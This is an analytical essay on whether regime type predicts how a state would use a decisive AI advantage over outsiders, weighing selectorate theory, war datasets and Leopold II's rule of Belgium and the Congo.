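# Does Regime Type Predict How a State Would Use a Decisive AI Advantage?

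## The claim that a democratic winner would be safer

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Much of the argument for winning that competition rests on the claim that, if AI makes one state too strong for any other to resist, the rest of the world will fare better under a democracy's power than under an autocracy's. Political scientists have spent decades studying related questions, such as whether democracies start fewer wars, how they treat the people they conquer, and whether their leaders keep public promises. They have had very little chance to study this case, because there are almost no modern examples of a state that nobody could resist.

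### How its proponents put it

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would become increasingly isolated, and at some point would do better to stop competing, take the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. He hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet collapse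 left liberal democracies on top. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, so he wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

Amodei kept this strategy in his 2026 essays but added conditions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he compared a contest between a state with powerful AI and states without it to a war between humans and mice. He wrote that a democratic coalition with the lead could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression, and he wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. Yet he ranked democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition as an arrangement among sovereign states, each with full authority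 over its own affairs. Members would still have to reject AI-powered repression, and he said the disadvantages of staying outside should be clear. In September, he shifted his emphasis to slowing the growth of AI capabilities without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* listed coordination with authoritarian governments as the third of three steps, "to the extent this is possible".

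Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the military side of the case more starkly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and well-prepared defences, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

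An authoritarian state with that lead could conquer the world, he argues, and its ruler could never be overthrown, because a robotic army and police would obey one person perfectly. In his account, the United States, as a democratic winner, would instead offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that it would win. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

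Aschenbrenner and Amodei therefore expect different things of a democratic winner. Aschenbrenner would leave the CCP in charge of China. Amodei, in 2024, wanted to use superiority to spread democracy, and *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a response to that essay, goes further and suggests using it to bargain for democratic reforms inside autocracies. Promising to leave other governments alone and working to change them could both be called "safer", but someone living under one of those governments would experience them very differently.

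### Five premises

Put together, these texts yield an argument with five premises.

1. One state gains a decisive advantage through AI.
2. That state's government controls the AI.
3. The regime is still what it was when the race began.
4. Regime type predicts how a state treats outsiders who cannot resist.
5. The difference is large enough to justify the risks of racing.

The main reason to doubt the first premise is nuclear retaliation. A rival could destroy several cities with only a few surviving warheads, so the leading state would have to find and disable nearly all of the rival's arsenal. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, using swarms of tiny drones, mass-produced interceptors and sensors that locate submarines. Amodei says only that he is not sure the deterrent would hold. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks more generally how a small lead in AI models becomes military domination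 when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

Bauschard also questions the second premise, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the 2024 forecasts have fared, likewise notes that Aschenbrenner's plan for the government to take over the leading AI laboratories depends on the AI remaining controllable. The first two premises concern engineering and military technology, and the study of regimes can do little to settle them. If both are granted for the sake of argument, nobody can stop the state, and its government controls its AI. Whether democracy would then protect anyone else from that state depends on the remaining three premises, which are the ones to test.

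The third premise is easy to overlook, because people usually identify the winner by the regime it has today. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* challenges it by arguing that superintelligence leads by default to a global dictatorship, whichever kind of state builds it. In the essay's scenario, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president can order the army to capture the data centres, but the AI can defeat the army. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a short scenario, and it assumes that one official can command the AI alone. But Aschenbrenner describes the same mechanism for dictators, and a perfectly obedient army could also obey someone who came to power through an election. Amodei has a related fear that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful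 of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

The fourth premise is central to the argument, but its proponents defend it least. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, states that the political systems that first build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that this responsibility should rest with elected governments. It does not explain why an elected government would look after people who cannot vote for it. Aschenbrenner comes closer to giving a reason. He says he does not know what the right values are, but trusts democracy because it allows experiment and the correction of errors. That argument is only as strong as democratic institutions' ability to correct errors, and elections correct those that voters notice and care about, which may not include harm to foreigners. Other critics reject the division into good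 democracies and bad autocracies, which a writer in Current Affairs calls simplistic.

The fifth premise is a comparison, and a little algebra makes its parts visible. Let *q* be the amount by which racing raises the chance that a democracy wins instead of an autocracy, and *D* the amount by which the world does better if it does. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe that racing adds, through war or through loss of control over AI, and *L* the loss if that happens. Racing pays only if

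*q* × *D* > *r* × *L*.

Suppose racing raises the chance of a democratic winner by 20 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 5. Racing is then worthwhile only if *D*, the gap between the two kinds of winner, is more than a quarter of *L*, the loss from catastrophe. If *L* is the end of civilisation, *D* has to be enormous, and it would not be enough for democracies to treat outsiders somewhat better on average.

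Proponents answer partly by disputing *r*. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would leave time to make AI safe but a two-month lead would not, and Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months for similar reasons. This is a reasonable argument for having a clear leader, but not for preferring a democratic one, because any state with a comfortable lead would have that time. Anthropic also notes that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. That is evidence about companies' current practices, and it bears more on accidents than on what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

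### What the terms mean

A *decisive advantage* is military or economic superiority so great that no other state, or group of states, could stop its holder from getting its way. The Gulf War coalition could do what it liked to the Iraqi army, but it still had to reckon with other states. Even in the period around 1991 that Amodei would like to make permanent, the United States did not have a decisive advantage, because the Soviet Union, and Russia after it, kept thousands of nuclear warheads.

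*Regime type* is how a state chooses and removes its leaders, and it ranges from full democracy to one-person rule. Researchers measure it mainly with two datasets. The Polity project gives each country a yearly score from −10 to +10, covering 1800 to 2018. Its coders judge how leaders come to office, how far other institutions constrain them, and how open political competition is. They score democratic and autocratic features separately, then subtract the autocratic score from the democratic one. By convention, countries that score 6 or more count as democracies, those that score −6 or less count as autocracies, and those in between count as mixed. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand country experts hundreds of questions and combines their answers statistically. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers fair elections,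 broad voting rights, and freedom of expression and association. Its liberal democracy index adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

Both datasets measure domestic institutions, and neither lowers a country's score for what it does to foreigners. This is useful, because otherwise the claim that democracies treat foreigners well would be partly true by definition. But it also means that a state can score well while ruling over people who have no part in its politics. Polity counts Britain as a democracy around 1900, when the British government ruled hundreds of millions of colonial subjects who could not vote in its elections.

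*Outsiders* are the governments and people of other states, who have no vote or formal say in the winning state. If the winner annexes a country and denies its people the vote, they are still outsiders, because the leader who rules them does not need their support.

### Outsiders and citizens

People who argue for a democratic winner often infer how a government would treat everyone else from how it treats its own people. Most of Aschenbrenner's case against the CCP, for example, concerns conduct inside China: the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the camps for Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, surveillance and censorship, and Xi Jinping's hold on power. Only the threat to Taiwan and the wish for a world order centred on China concern how the CCP would treat others. Aschenbrenner grants that he does not know the CCP's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even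 with superintelligence.

A government's treatment of its own citizens does not establish how it would treat foreigners. A dictator represses citizens because they could overthrow him, and distant foreigners usually pose no such threat. Colonial Britain abused people abroad despite its good record at home. The two may still be connected. Anthropic points out that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent, and a government that has built a system of repression could extend it to conquered territory with little extra effort. But demonstrating a connection would require evidence about how governments treat outsiders.

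The separation also keeps a good argument about repression at home from depending on a weaker one about conduct abroad. Amodei wants democracies to lead partly to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries, and in January 2026 he wrote that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression. Someone can accept both points and still doubt that an American government would be gentle with countries that could not resist it.

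### What a winner could do

"Safer" covers several kinds of conduct, and a theory may predict that a democratic winner would engage in less of one but more of another. The table lists six kinds and the role each plays in the proponents' writing.

| Outcome | What the powerful state does | In the case for a democratic winner |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Occupies or annexes territory and rules its people | Aschenbrenner fears it from an authoritarian winner |
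| Coercion | Uses threats to make other governments act as it wishes, which political scientists call compellence | Amodei's "stick" is partly this |
| Installing a friendly government | Removes a foreign leader or regime and puts a compliant one in its place | Amodei's proposal to weaken autocracies from within comes close |
| Economic extraction | Takes resources, tribute or one-sided terms of trade | Gets little attention from either author |
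| Restraint | Chooses not to threaten another state's survival or self-government although it could | Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference |
| Sharing of benefits | Gives outsiders medicine, technology or income that it could keep | Both authors offer it, with conditions attached |

These outcomes can occur together. Amodei's 2024 strategy combines sharing with coercion, since a country that refuses the bargain loses the benefits and faces a superior military. A winner could also show restraint without sharing. It could neither threaten nor help the rest of the world, which could leave outsiders very poor if AI produces most wealth. A promise of restraint may not be credible once nobody can punish the state for breaking it.

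### Evidence from states with something to fear

Nearly all the data on how democracies and autocracies behave come from states that others could hurt. Rivals could fight back, arm the victim, form an alliance or cut off trade. Even a great power attacking a very weak state had to consider how other great powers would respond. The claim that a democratic winner would be safer is about a state that no longer faces these threats.

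Suppose a leader attacks a weaker state when the gain is greater than *wc* + *n*. Here *c* is the harm that the target and its friends can inflict in return, *w* is how much that harm matters to the leader politically, and *n* is the leader's reluctance to wrong outsiders even when no one can retaliate. Democracies might attack less often because voters punish leaders for wars that harm their country, which makes *w* larger, or because democratic habits carry over into foreign policy, which makes *n* larger.

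Under the first explanation alone, *n* is zero for everyone. If the gain from attacking is 20 and the possible harm, *c*, is 10, a democratic leader with *w* = 3 counts the harm as 30 and does not attack, while an autocrat with *w* = 1 counts it as 10 and attacks. A researcher looking at this record would correctly conclude that the democracy is more peaceful. But if AI reduces *c* to 1, the two leaders count the harm as 3 and 1, and both attack. Under the second explanation, the democrat's reluctance does not depend on *c*, so the difference remains. The two explanations fit the old record equally well but make opposite predictions about a decisive advantage, so a statistical finding that democracies fight less is of limited help until we know why they do.

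The opposite error is also possible. Fear restrains autocrats too, so an autocrat who has faced stronger neighbours may look milder in the data than he would be without them. Removing that fear could narrow or widen the gap between democracies and autocracies.

The most informative cases are those in which *c* was already low: colonial wars, interventions by great powers in small countries, and the few periods when one state was far ahead of all others. These cases are few, and they are imperfect because the stronger state nearly always had some rival. Britain and the United States account for a large part of the democratic record at the top of the scale, so it is hard to separate what democracies do from what those two countries did.

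## Selectorate theory and the decision to attack a weak state

If democracies behave well abroad because their leaders fear failure, the good behaviour should fade once those leaders cannot fail. Selectorate theory gives an exact account of why democratic leaders might fear failure more than autocrats do. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it in a series of papers and a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, and derives their policies, including their wars, from the number of people whose support they need. Democratic values play no part in it. In the terms used earlier, the theory explains why *w*, the political weight of harm from a war, might be larger in a democracy, and it leaves *n*, the reluctance to wrong people who cannot retaliate, at zero.

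### How leaders pay for support

The selectorate, *S*, is everyone in a state who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the leader's supporters. In a modern democracy it is the electorate, and in a one-party state it may be the party's members. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. A dictator may need only a few generals, officials and relatives. A prime minister in a two-party parliamentary system needs just over half the votes in just over half the constituencies, so *W* is about a quarter of the voters.

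Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, give the leader a fixed revenue, *R*, and two ways to win support with it. She can provide public goods, which benefit everyone in the state, such as security or the rule of law. She can also hand out private goods, such as contracts or bribes, which go only to members of her coalition. She keeps whatever is left, so

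*R* = spending on public goods + *W* × private goods per supporter + what the leader keeps.

Private goods become more expensive as the winning coalition (*W*) grows, because more people have to receive them, while a public good costs the same however many supporters the leader has. In an example from the selectorate literature, a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. Her supporters prefer cash if there are 10 of them, because each gets $100, but they prefer the public good if there are 100, because each would get only $10. The public good becomes the better option once the coalition is larger than 50. Most real policies provide both kinds of good. A defence budget, for example, protects everybody, but the leader can still award the contracts to her friends.

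The size of the selectorate matters because it determines how loyal the supporters are. In each round of the model, a challenger makes a rival offer. The leader falls if the challenger draws away enough of her supporters to leave her with fewer than *W* and wins over at least *W* people himself. But nobody can rely on his promises for later years, because once in office he finds out whom he prefers and picks a new coalition from the whole selectorate. Someone who helped him to power has only a *W*/*S* chance of being in it.

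Now suppose that a leader extracts spoils worth 20 a year from a weaker neighbour and shares them among her supporters, and that the selectorate has 2,000 members. A dictator with a coalition of 10 can give each supporter 2, while a democrat with a coalition of 1,000 can give each 0.02. A dictator's supporter who defects gives up a certain 2 next year for a 1-in-200 chance of 2 under the challenger, which is worth 0.01, so defecting costs 1.99. A democrat's supporter gives up a certain 0.02 for an even chance of 0.02, so defecting costs 0.01. The same spoils therefore give the dictator's supporters a strong reason to stay loyal and the democrat's supporters almost none, and the dictator can probably afford to keep some for herself.

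The democrat therefore has to reward her supporters with public goods. If 20 buys a public good worth 0.1 to each citizen, her thousand supporters prefer it to their share of the cash, whereas the dictator's ten do not. This benefits the democracy's own citizens. A larger coalition changes how the leader uses the spoils and whether they are worth having, but the people of the neighbouring state belong to neither *S* nor *W*, and no leader in the model loses anything when they suffer.

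### Effort and caution in war

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) applied this reasoning to war in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*. Their two main results are that leaders with large coalitions put more of their resources into winning and that they start only wars they expect to win.

The first result holds because a democrat has to divide private goods among more supporters. Suppose a leader has 20 in reserve, spending it on the army would turn certain defeat into certain victory, and victory is worth 0.5 to each citizen. If the leader instead divides the reserve among supporters, a dictator with ten supporters can give each of them 2, while a democrat with a thousand can give each only 0.02. The dictator's supporters would rather take the money and lose the war, but the democrat's would rather win. In this simple case, a leader makes the extra effort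 when victory is worth more to each supporter than a share of the reserve, *R*/*W*, and this condition is easier to meet when *W* is large.

Leaders who stay in office by providing good policy are cautious because everyone in the country suffers from a lost war, and such leaders are likely to lose office after one. A dictator can lose the war, go on paying her supporters and survive. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) contrasts Anthony Eden, who resigned as British prime minister after the failed attempt to retake the Suez Canal in 1956, with Saddam Hussein, whose core supporters stayed loyal after a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait and helped him crush the uprisings that followed.

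The theory explains peace between democracies without assuming that they like or respect each other. If two democracies of similar strength fought, both would try hard, so neither can be confident of victory and both have reason to settle. When one democracy is much stronger, that reasoning no longer applies, and the theory predicts that the weaker one will generally back down. This also avoids war, but the stronger democracy may get everything it asked for.

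They saw this lack of sentiment as a strength. The course notes *Chapter 6 Selectorate theory (Week 8)* list two things that, according to the 1999 paper, explanations based on democratic norms cannot account for: colonial conquest and covert operations against other democracies. A theory in which leaders attack when they expect to win, and when their supporters benefit, can explain both.

### When victory becomes certain

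A simplified version of the leader's decision shows what an overwhelming advantage does to this caution. Let *v* be the chance of victory, *f* the chance that a defeat would bring the leader down, and *O* the value she places on holding office. If she cares only about the gain from attacking and the risk to her position, she attacks when

gain > (1 − *v*) × *f* × *O*.

In a hypothetical case, the gain is 12 and the office is worth 100. Defeat removes the leader of a large coalition 80 per cent of the time and the leader of a small coalition 20 per cent of the time.

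| Chance of victory | Expected loss, large coalition | Expected loss, small coalition | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | Small coalition only |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | Small coalition only |
| 90% | 8 | 2 | Both |
| 99% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Both |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Both |

The large-coalition leader attacks only if the chance of victory is above 85 per cent, while the small-coalition leader needs only 40 per cent. Between those two figures, the democracy is clearly the safer neighbour for a weak state. Above 85 per cent both leaders attack. When victory is certain, the risk of losing office after a defeat restrains neither of them, even though the democracy's institutions are unchanged and its voters would still punish a defeat.

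Another restraint can remain, because even a certain victory costs money and people may die. If the attack costs each citizen 0.05 and the spoils are again 20, the dictator's ten supporters gain 1.95 each after that cost. The democrat's thousand supporters lose 0.03 each, so the democrat does not attack.

The two regimes do differ here, but the difference depends on the particular numbers. If the spoils are 100, each of the thousand supporters receives 0.1 and gains from the war. The war is also worthwhile if the cost per citizen falls below 0.02, or if the leader can turn victory into a public good that her voters value more than what they spent. A state with a decisive advantage would face low costs and could take very large spoils. It might also regard a lasting end to every foreign threat as a valuable public good.

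### Wars and disputes since 1816

In 2004 the same four authors tested five new predictions on data for up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. They separated wars from lesser disputes with a five-point hostility scale, where levels 1 to 3 involve no force, level 4 means limited force and level 5 means war. They asked whether leaders with large coalitions responded differently to their odds of winning than leaders with small ones.

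Leaders with large coalitions were more selective about fighting wars when the odds of victory were not overwhelming, and also, to a lesser degree, about entering disputes short of war. Leaders with small coalitions were about as willing to enter a dispute or a war at poor odds as at good ones. The results held whether the odds were measured on a continuous scale or with a cut-off, and they changed little after allowing for fixed differences between countries.

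This is good evidence that democratic leaders avoid doubtful wars, but not that they spare states they are sure to beat, because the observed caution applies to odds short of overwhelming. If democratic leaders become more willing to fight as their odds improve, and autocrats do not respond to the odds, then better odds narrow the gap between them and could eventually reverse it.

The record offers only limited evidence on this point. A government that faces certain defeat will often give in before fighting starts, so the hopeless wars that do occur may be unusual.

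The 2004 study also found that, when a war did not end quickly, democracies tried harder than autocracies to win, and that they demobilised much more slowly afterwards. An enemy should not count on a democracy losing interest after a difficult start. Slow demobilisation also keeps the victor's forces available after the fighting stops, which is useful if it wants to coerce the loser.

### Land, policy and the enemy leader

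The size of a leader's coalition should also affect what the leader wants from a victory. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2006), in *Selection institutions and war aims*, predict that leaders with small coalitions are more likely to seek territory, because it adds to the state's resources, which they can use to pay their supporters or keep for themselves. Leaders with large coalitions gain less from this, for the same reason as in the spoils example. They are more likely to want the other state to change its policy in a way their whole public might value, such as by ending its support for an armed group.

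A victor can hold captured territory with its own troops, but it relies on the loser to carry out a change of policy, and the loser may stop once the victor's army leaves. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One solution is to remove the leader who might break the agreement, so Morrow and his co-authors expect states with large coalitions to be more willing to keep fighting until they have done so.

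They tested these predictions on the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, a long-running record of times when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. They report only "some support" for their argument, so the prediction about war aims is less secure than the finding that democracies choose their wars carefully.

The four authors expected a victorious democracy, all else being equal, to be more likely to depose a defeated democratic leader than a defeated autocrat. An autocrat can follow the victor's orders as long as he keeps enough money to pay his few supporters, but a democrat has to satisfy voters, who may throw her out if she carries out a foreign government's wishes. They added that wars between democracies are rare, because the weaker one usually backs down first. Still, the incentive is a problem for Amodei's hope that democracies would use military superiority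 to spread democracy, since a compliant dictator may be easier to deal with than an elected government.

A lasting decisive advantage would change the commitment problem too. The winner could return whenever the loser broke the agreement, so it would have less need to replace the loser's government. But replacing it would also take few resources. We cannot infer from the theory which consideration would matter more.

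### If the weak state gives in

Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that a weak state's ability to avoid war by making concessions undermines selectorate theory's claim to explain peace. In their view, the 1999 result comes from a few modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. When they model a crisis as an ultimatum, in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights, the theory no longer clearly predicts a democratic peace.

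An example shows why an ultimatum makes such a difference. Two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 5. If the stronger state would win 70 per cent of the time, the weaker one expects 30 − 5 = 25 from fighting, so the stronger state can demand 75, leave 25, and avoid a war. If greater effort raises its chance of victory to 90 per cent, it can demand 95. If it is sure to win, it can demand everything. There is no war in any of these cases, so greater effort improves the stronger state's terms without making peace more likely. A war would need some other cause, such as a mistake about how much the weaker side will concede.

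The theory's supporters can reply that the data show large-coalition leaders to be choosy, however one models the bargaining. Arena and Nicoletti do not reject the theory entirely, since the size of the winning coalition is still central to their revised version. But their objection is especially important when one side is overwhelmingly strong. If the weaker side always gives in, a count of wars would find none, even though the stronger side took whatever it wanted.

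They also question whether large coalitions lead to public goods. In their models, leaders of more inclusive regimes do not necessarily rely on public goods, though they may be more likely to provide club goods. Many people can share a club good, but the provider can exclude others from it, as with a subsidised service open only to some groups. In the spoils example, the democrat gained little from plunder because 20 split among 1,000 supporters is almost nothing each. If she can spend the spoils on something that all 1,000 supporters share and nobody else can use, plunder becomes more attractive to her. Voters in a democracy could benefit greatly from a foreign resource that their government seized and used this way.

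### Coalition size or democracy?

The most damaging criticism of the theory's evidence was statistical. The 2003 book presented many tests in which *W* appeared to explain prosperity, public health, civil liberties and peace, even after controlling for how democratic each country was. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the tests did not actually control for democracy. They included only the part of each country's democracy score that *W* and *S* could not predict. *W* and democracy have a correlation of 0.8, and this procedure attributed everything they jointly explained to *W*. The estimate for *W* was therefore the same as if the tests had left democracy out.

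Clarke and Stone restored the actual scores and reran 70 of the book's results. In 28 of them, *W* or *W*/*S* no longer had a statistically significant effect, and in another 5 the effect was significant but had changed direction. The original procedure had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. Under that procedure, moving from the smallest to the largest coalition appeared to add 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate.

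One of the results that changed was the link between coalition size and war. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2006), the longer working paper behind the article, reports that the book's models had associated larger coalitions with fewer wars, with coefficients on *W* of −2.11 and −1.61. After the correction, the coefficients were +0.84 and +1.84, and only the second was statistically significant. So among countries with similar democracy scores and incomes, those with larger measured coalitions fought no fewer wars and possibly more. Democracies could still be more peaceful, but something other than coalition size would have to explain it.

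Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion that *W* explains little. They dropped the faulty procedure and ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than *W*. *W* had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and explained more than the rest of democracy did for 25 of them. These results strongly support the claim that large coalitions lead to better government at home, but they do not restore the specific claim about war or show what leaders do to people outside the country.

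Part of the trouble is that nobody has a good way to measure the size of a winning coalition. The book measures *W* with four yes-or-no items, so it can take only five values. One item records whether the regime is civilian or military. The others, from the Polity data, record whether people compete for the top office, whether the office is open to people outside a ruling family, and whether stable groups compete for influence. Clarke and Stone point out that a full score shows that a country meets four conditions for being a democracy, but is little evidence of how many supporters its leader needs. The book measures *S* by whether the country has a legislature and, if so, whether its members are elected or appointed. The resulting values of *W* and *W*/*S* have a correlation of 0.99, so these tests cannot separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of loyalty.

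In autocracies the difficulty is also conceptual, because formal rules may not reveal whose support a dictator needs. The theorists based their own estimate for North Korea on conversations with specialists on the country.

Clarke and Stone tried an alternative measure, which the political scientist G. Bingham Powell had compiled for 20 countries with elections between 1967 and 1994. It gives the share of voters who chose a party that joined the government, which is much closer to the theory's *W*/*S*. Of the 32 results they tried to reproduce with it, 2 supported the theory, 10 contradicted it, 17 showed no significant effect, and 3 had too little data. Powell's measure covers only democracies, so it can test whether broader governments behave differently from narrower ones, but it cannot compare democracies with dictatorships, where most of the variation in *W* should lie.

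When Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested their 2025 model, they counted a country as a large-coalition system if its Polity score was above 7, rather than using a measure of *W*, even though Smith is one of the theory's founders. So the newest evidence for the theory is about democracy as Polity measures it, and any effect of democracy may or may not work through the size of the coalition.

### Long-serving leaders and powerful states

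The 2025 study adds the leader's time in office to the theory. A new leader does not know which of her supporters she likes and trusts. She learns gradually and replaces the ones she distrusts. Those who remain become increasingly confident that they will keep receiving private goods, so they have less reason to remove her. Suppose she needs the support of a tenth of the selectorate and has a 50 per cent chance in each period of detecting a supporter she would rather replace. Under the study's formula, a supporter's chance of keeping his place rises from 55 per cent in the first period to 89 per cent five periods later.

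Dictators rely more on private goods, so they become more secure in office every year. A democratic leader's position improves only slightly, because her supporters expect similar public goods from whoever replaces her. Valenzuela Correa and Smith therefore predict that new autocrats are as cautious as democrats about starting disputes but become less cautious with time. They also expect established autocrats to put less effort into the disputes they enter, since spending the money on private goods helps them more.

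The test of the predictions about disputes used monthly data on the leaders of 178 countries from 1840 to 2014, with more than 156,000 observations. Democratic and autocratic leaders started disputes at similar rates when they first took office. The rate then rose for autocrats and fell for democrats, and the gap was clearest for disputes that the leader had started and that became violent. The pattern was weaker for who became a target, as expected, since leaders have more control over the disputes they start. So part of the gap between regimes reflects how long their leaders have been in power.

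The study also contains some evidence on whether power changes how democracies behave, though this was not its main subject. It measures power as a country's share of the world's total capabilities, using an index of military personnel and spending, iron and steel production, energy use and population. In the basic model, powerful states started far more disputes than weak ones, among both democracies and non-democracies. The effect of power looked slightly smaller for democracies, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding, both with and without controls for fixed differences between countries and years.

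The result changed when they added income, population and economic growth, which limited the data to a shorter period. Power then increased the rate at which democracies started disputes significantly more than it did for autocracies. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a democracy with a new leader is less likely to start a dispute than an equally powerful autocracy if it has less than about a tenth of the world's capabilities, and more likely if it has more.

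This result is weak evidence because it depends on the choice of control variables and because the United States accounts for nearly all the recent cases of a democracy that powerful. Still, the study offers no consistent evidence that democracies use great power more gently than autocracies do.

### The prediction for a state that cannot lose

In the 2025 model, a leader starts a dispute if its value to her personally is greater than the value of office multiplied by the resulting drop in her chance of keeping office. Disputes normally reduce that chance because they are risky and wasteful. But for a state with a decisive advantage, if victory is certain and takes few resources, and the public benefits from it, the dispute improves her chance instead. She then has a political reason to attack even if she would personally prefer not to.

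That reason may be stronger in a democracy. A secure dictator gains little from a popular victory because she would stay in office anyway, but an elected leader in a close race could gain a great deal. Valenzuela Correa and Smith mention Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, who ordered an air strike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before the election of June 1981. The strike succeeded, and his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its main rival. One case is not enough to show that the strike won the election, and the strike carried serious risks. With a decisive AI advantage, any elected leader could order such an operation at much less risk.

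The theory still predicts that the two kinds of winner would act differently. The small-coalition winner takes land and resources, because a few supporters can become rich from them and the leader can keep the rest. The large-coalition winner has less use for plunder because it must divide the proceeds among millions, unless it can turn them into something they all share. It cares more about whether other governments follow policies its voters want, and it is more willing to remove governments that won't. It has no reason to fight if a concession or a payment would get the same policy.

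How an outside state would fare therefore depends on what the winner's supporters want from it. A poor state with valuable minerals and a cooperative government would probably be safer if the winner were a democracy. A state with little worth taking might be safer under an autocratic winner if its government shelters a movement that a democratic winner's voters would fear.

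## How conquered foreigners fare under democracies and autocracies

Conquered people without a vote pay the winning state's taxes and obey its soldiers, but they remain outsiders because its leader does not need their support. Leopold II of Belgium shows what this can mean for them, because he ruled two countries at once under very different institutions.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II was Belgium's constitutional monarch from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats this as a natural experiment. Leopold's character and upbringing were the same in both places, so they cannot explain why he governed them so differently.

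In Belgium, Leopold II had real power and twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he had to work with governments that depended on an elected parliament. He supported a large public works programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment. In 1889 he backed a law that banned the employment of children under 12 and limited older children to a 12-hour day.

In the Congo, Leopold II needed only a small armed force, the Force Publique. He paid its members low salaries and large commissions for delivering rubber. They beat, maimed and killed people who missed their quotas, and cut off hands to prove how many supposed rebels they had killed. They built roads only where the roads helped get rubber to market, and Belgium sent the Congo almost no goods except weapons for the force. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. Nobody took a census at the time,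 so any figure is uncertain.

Selectorate theory predicts the difference between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo, because he needed broad support in Belgium but only a few armed men in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold's rule of the Congo is better evidence of his preferences, because he inherited Belgium's institutions but was free to choose the Congo's.

The Belgian half of the comparison fits the theory less well. Early in Leopold's reign, only about 2 per cent of Belgians could vote (137,000 of nearly six million). Bueno de Mesquita replies that this was a broad electorate for its day, and that Leopold later supported votes for all men. But many of the workers and children who benefited from the reforms of the 1880s had no vote when parliament passed them. Something else must have helped to protect them, perhaps fear of unrest or a belief that they were part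 of the nation. Either could have protected Belgians who had no vote without helping people in the Congo.

Bueno de Mesquita also considers whether racism explains the contrast, and concludes that it is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain rule like Leopold's. He compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in the independent Congo in 1965 and ruled for 32 years. Mobutu was of the same race as his subjects, but like Leopold he relied on a small coalition and stole on an enormous scale. Under him, incomes were well below the African average and torture was more common than in most of Africa.

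The comparison between Leopold and Mobutu shows that a ruler can plunder people of his own race. It is weaker evidence that race made little difference to Leopold's conduct, because by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands. If similar institutions produced such different death tolls, other causes must have mattered a great deal.

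Mobutu's victims were also his fellow citizens. In an autocracy, most citizens, like conquered foreigners, are outside the winning coalition, so citizenship gives them little protection. It gives much more in a democracy, so we should expect democracies to have the widest gap between how they treat citizens and how they treat conquered foreigners.

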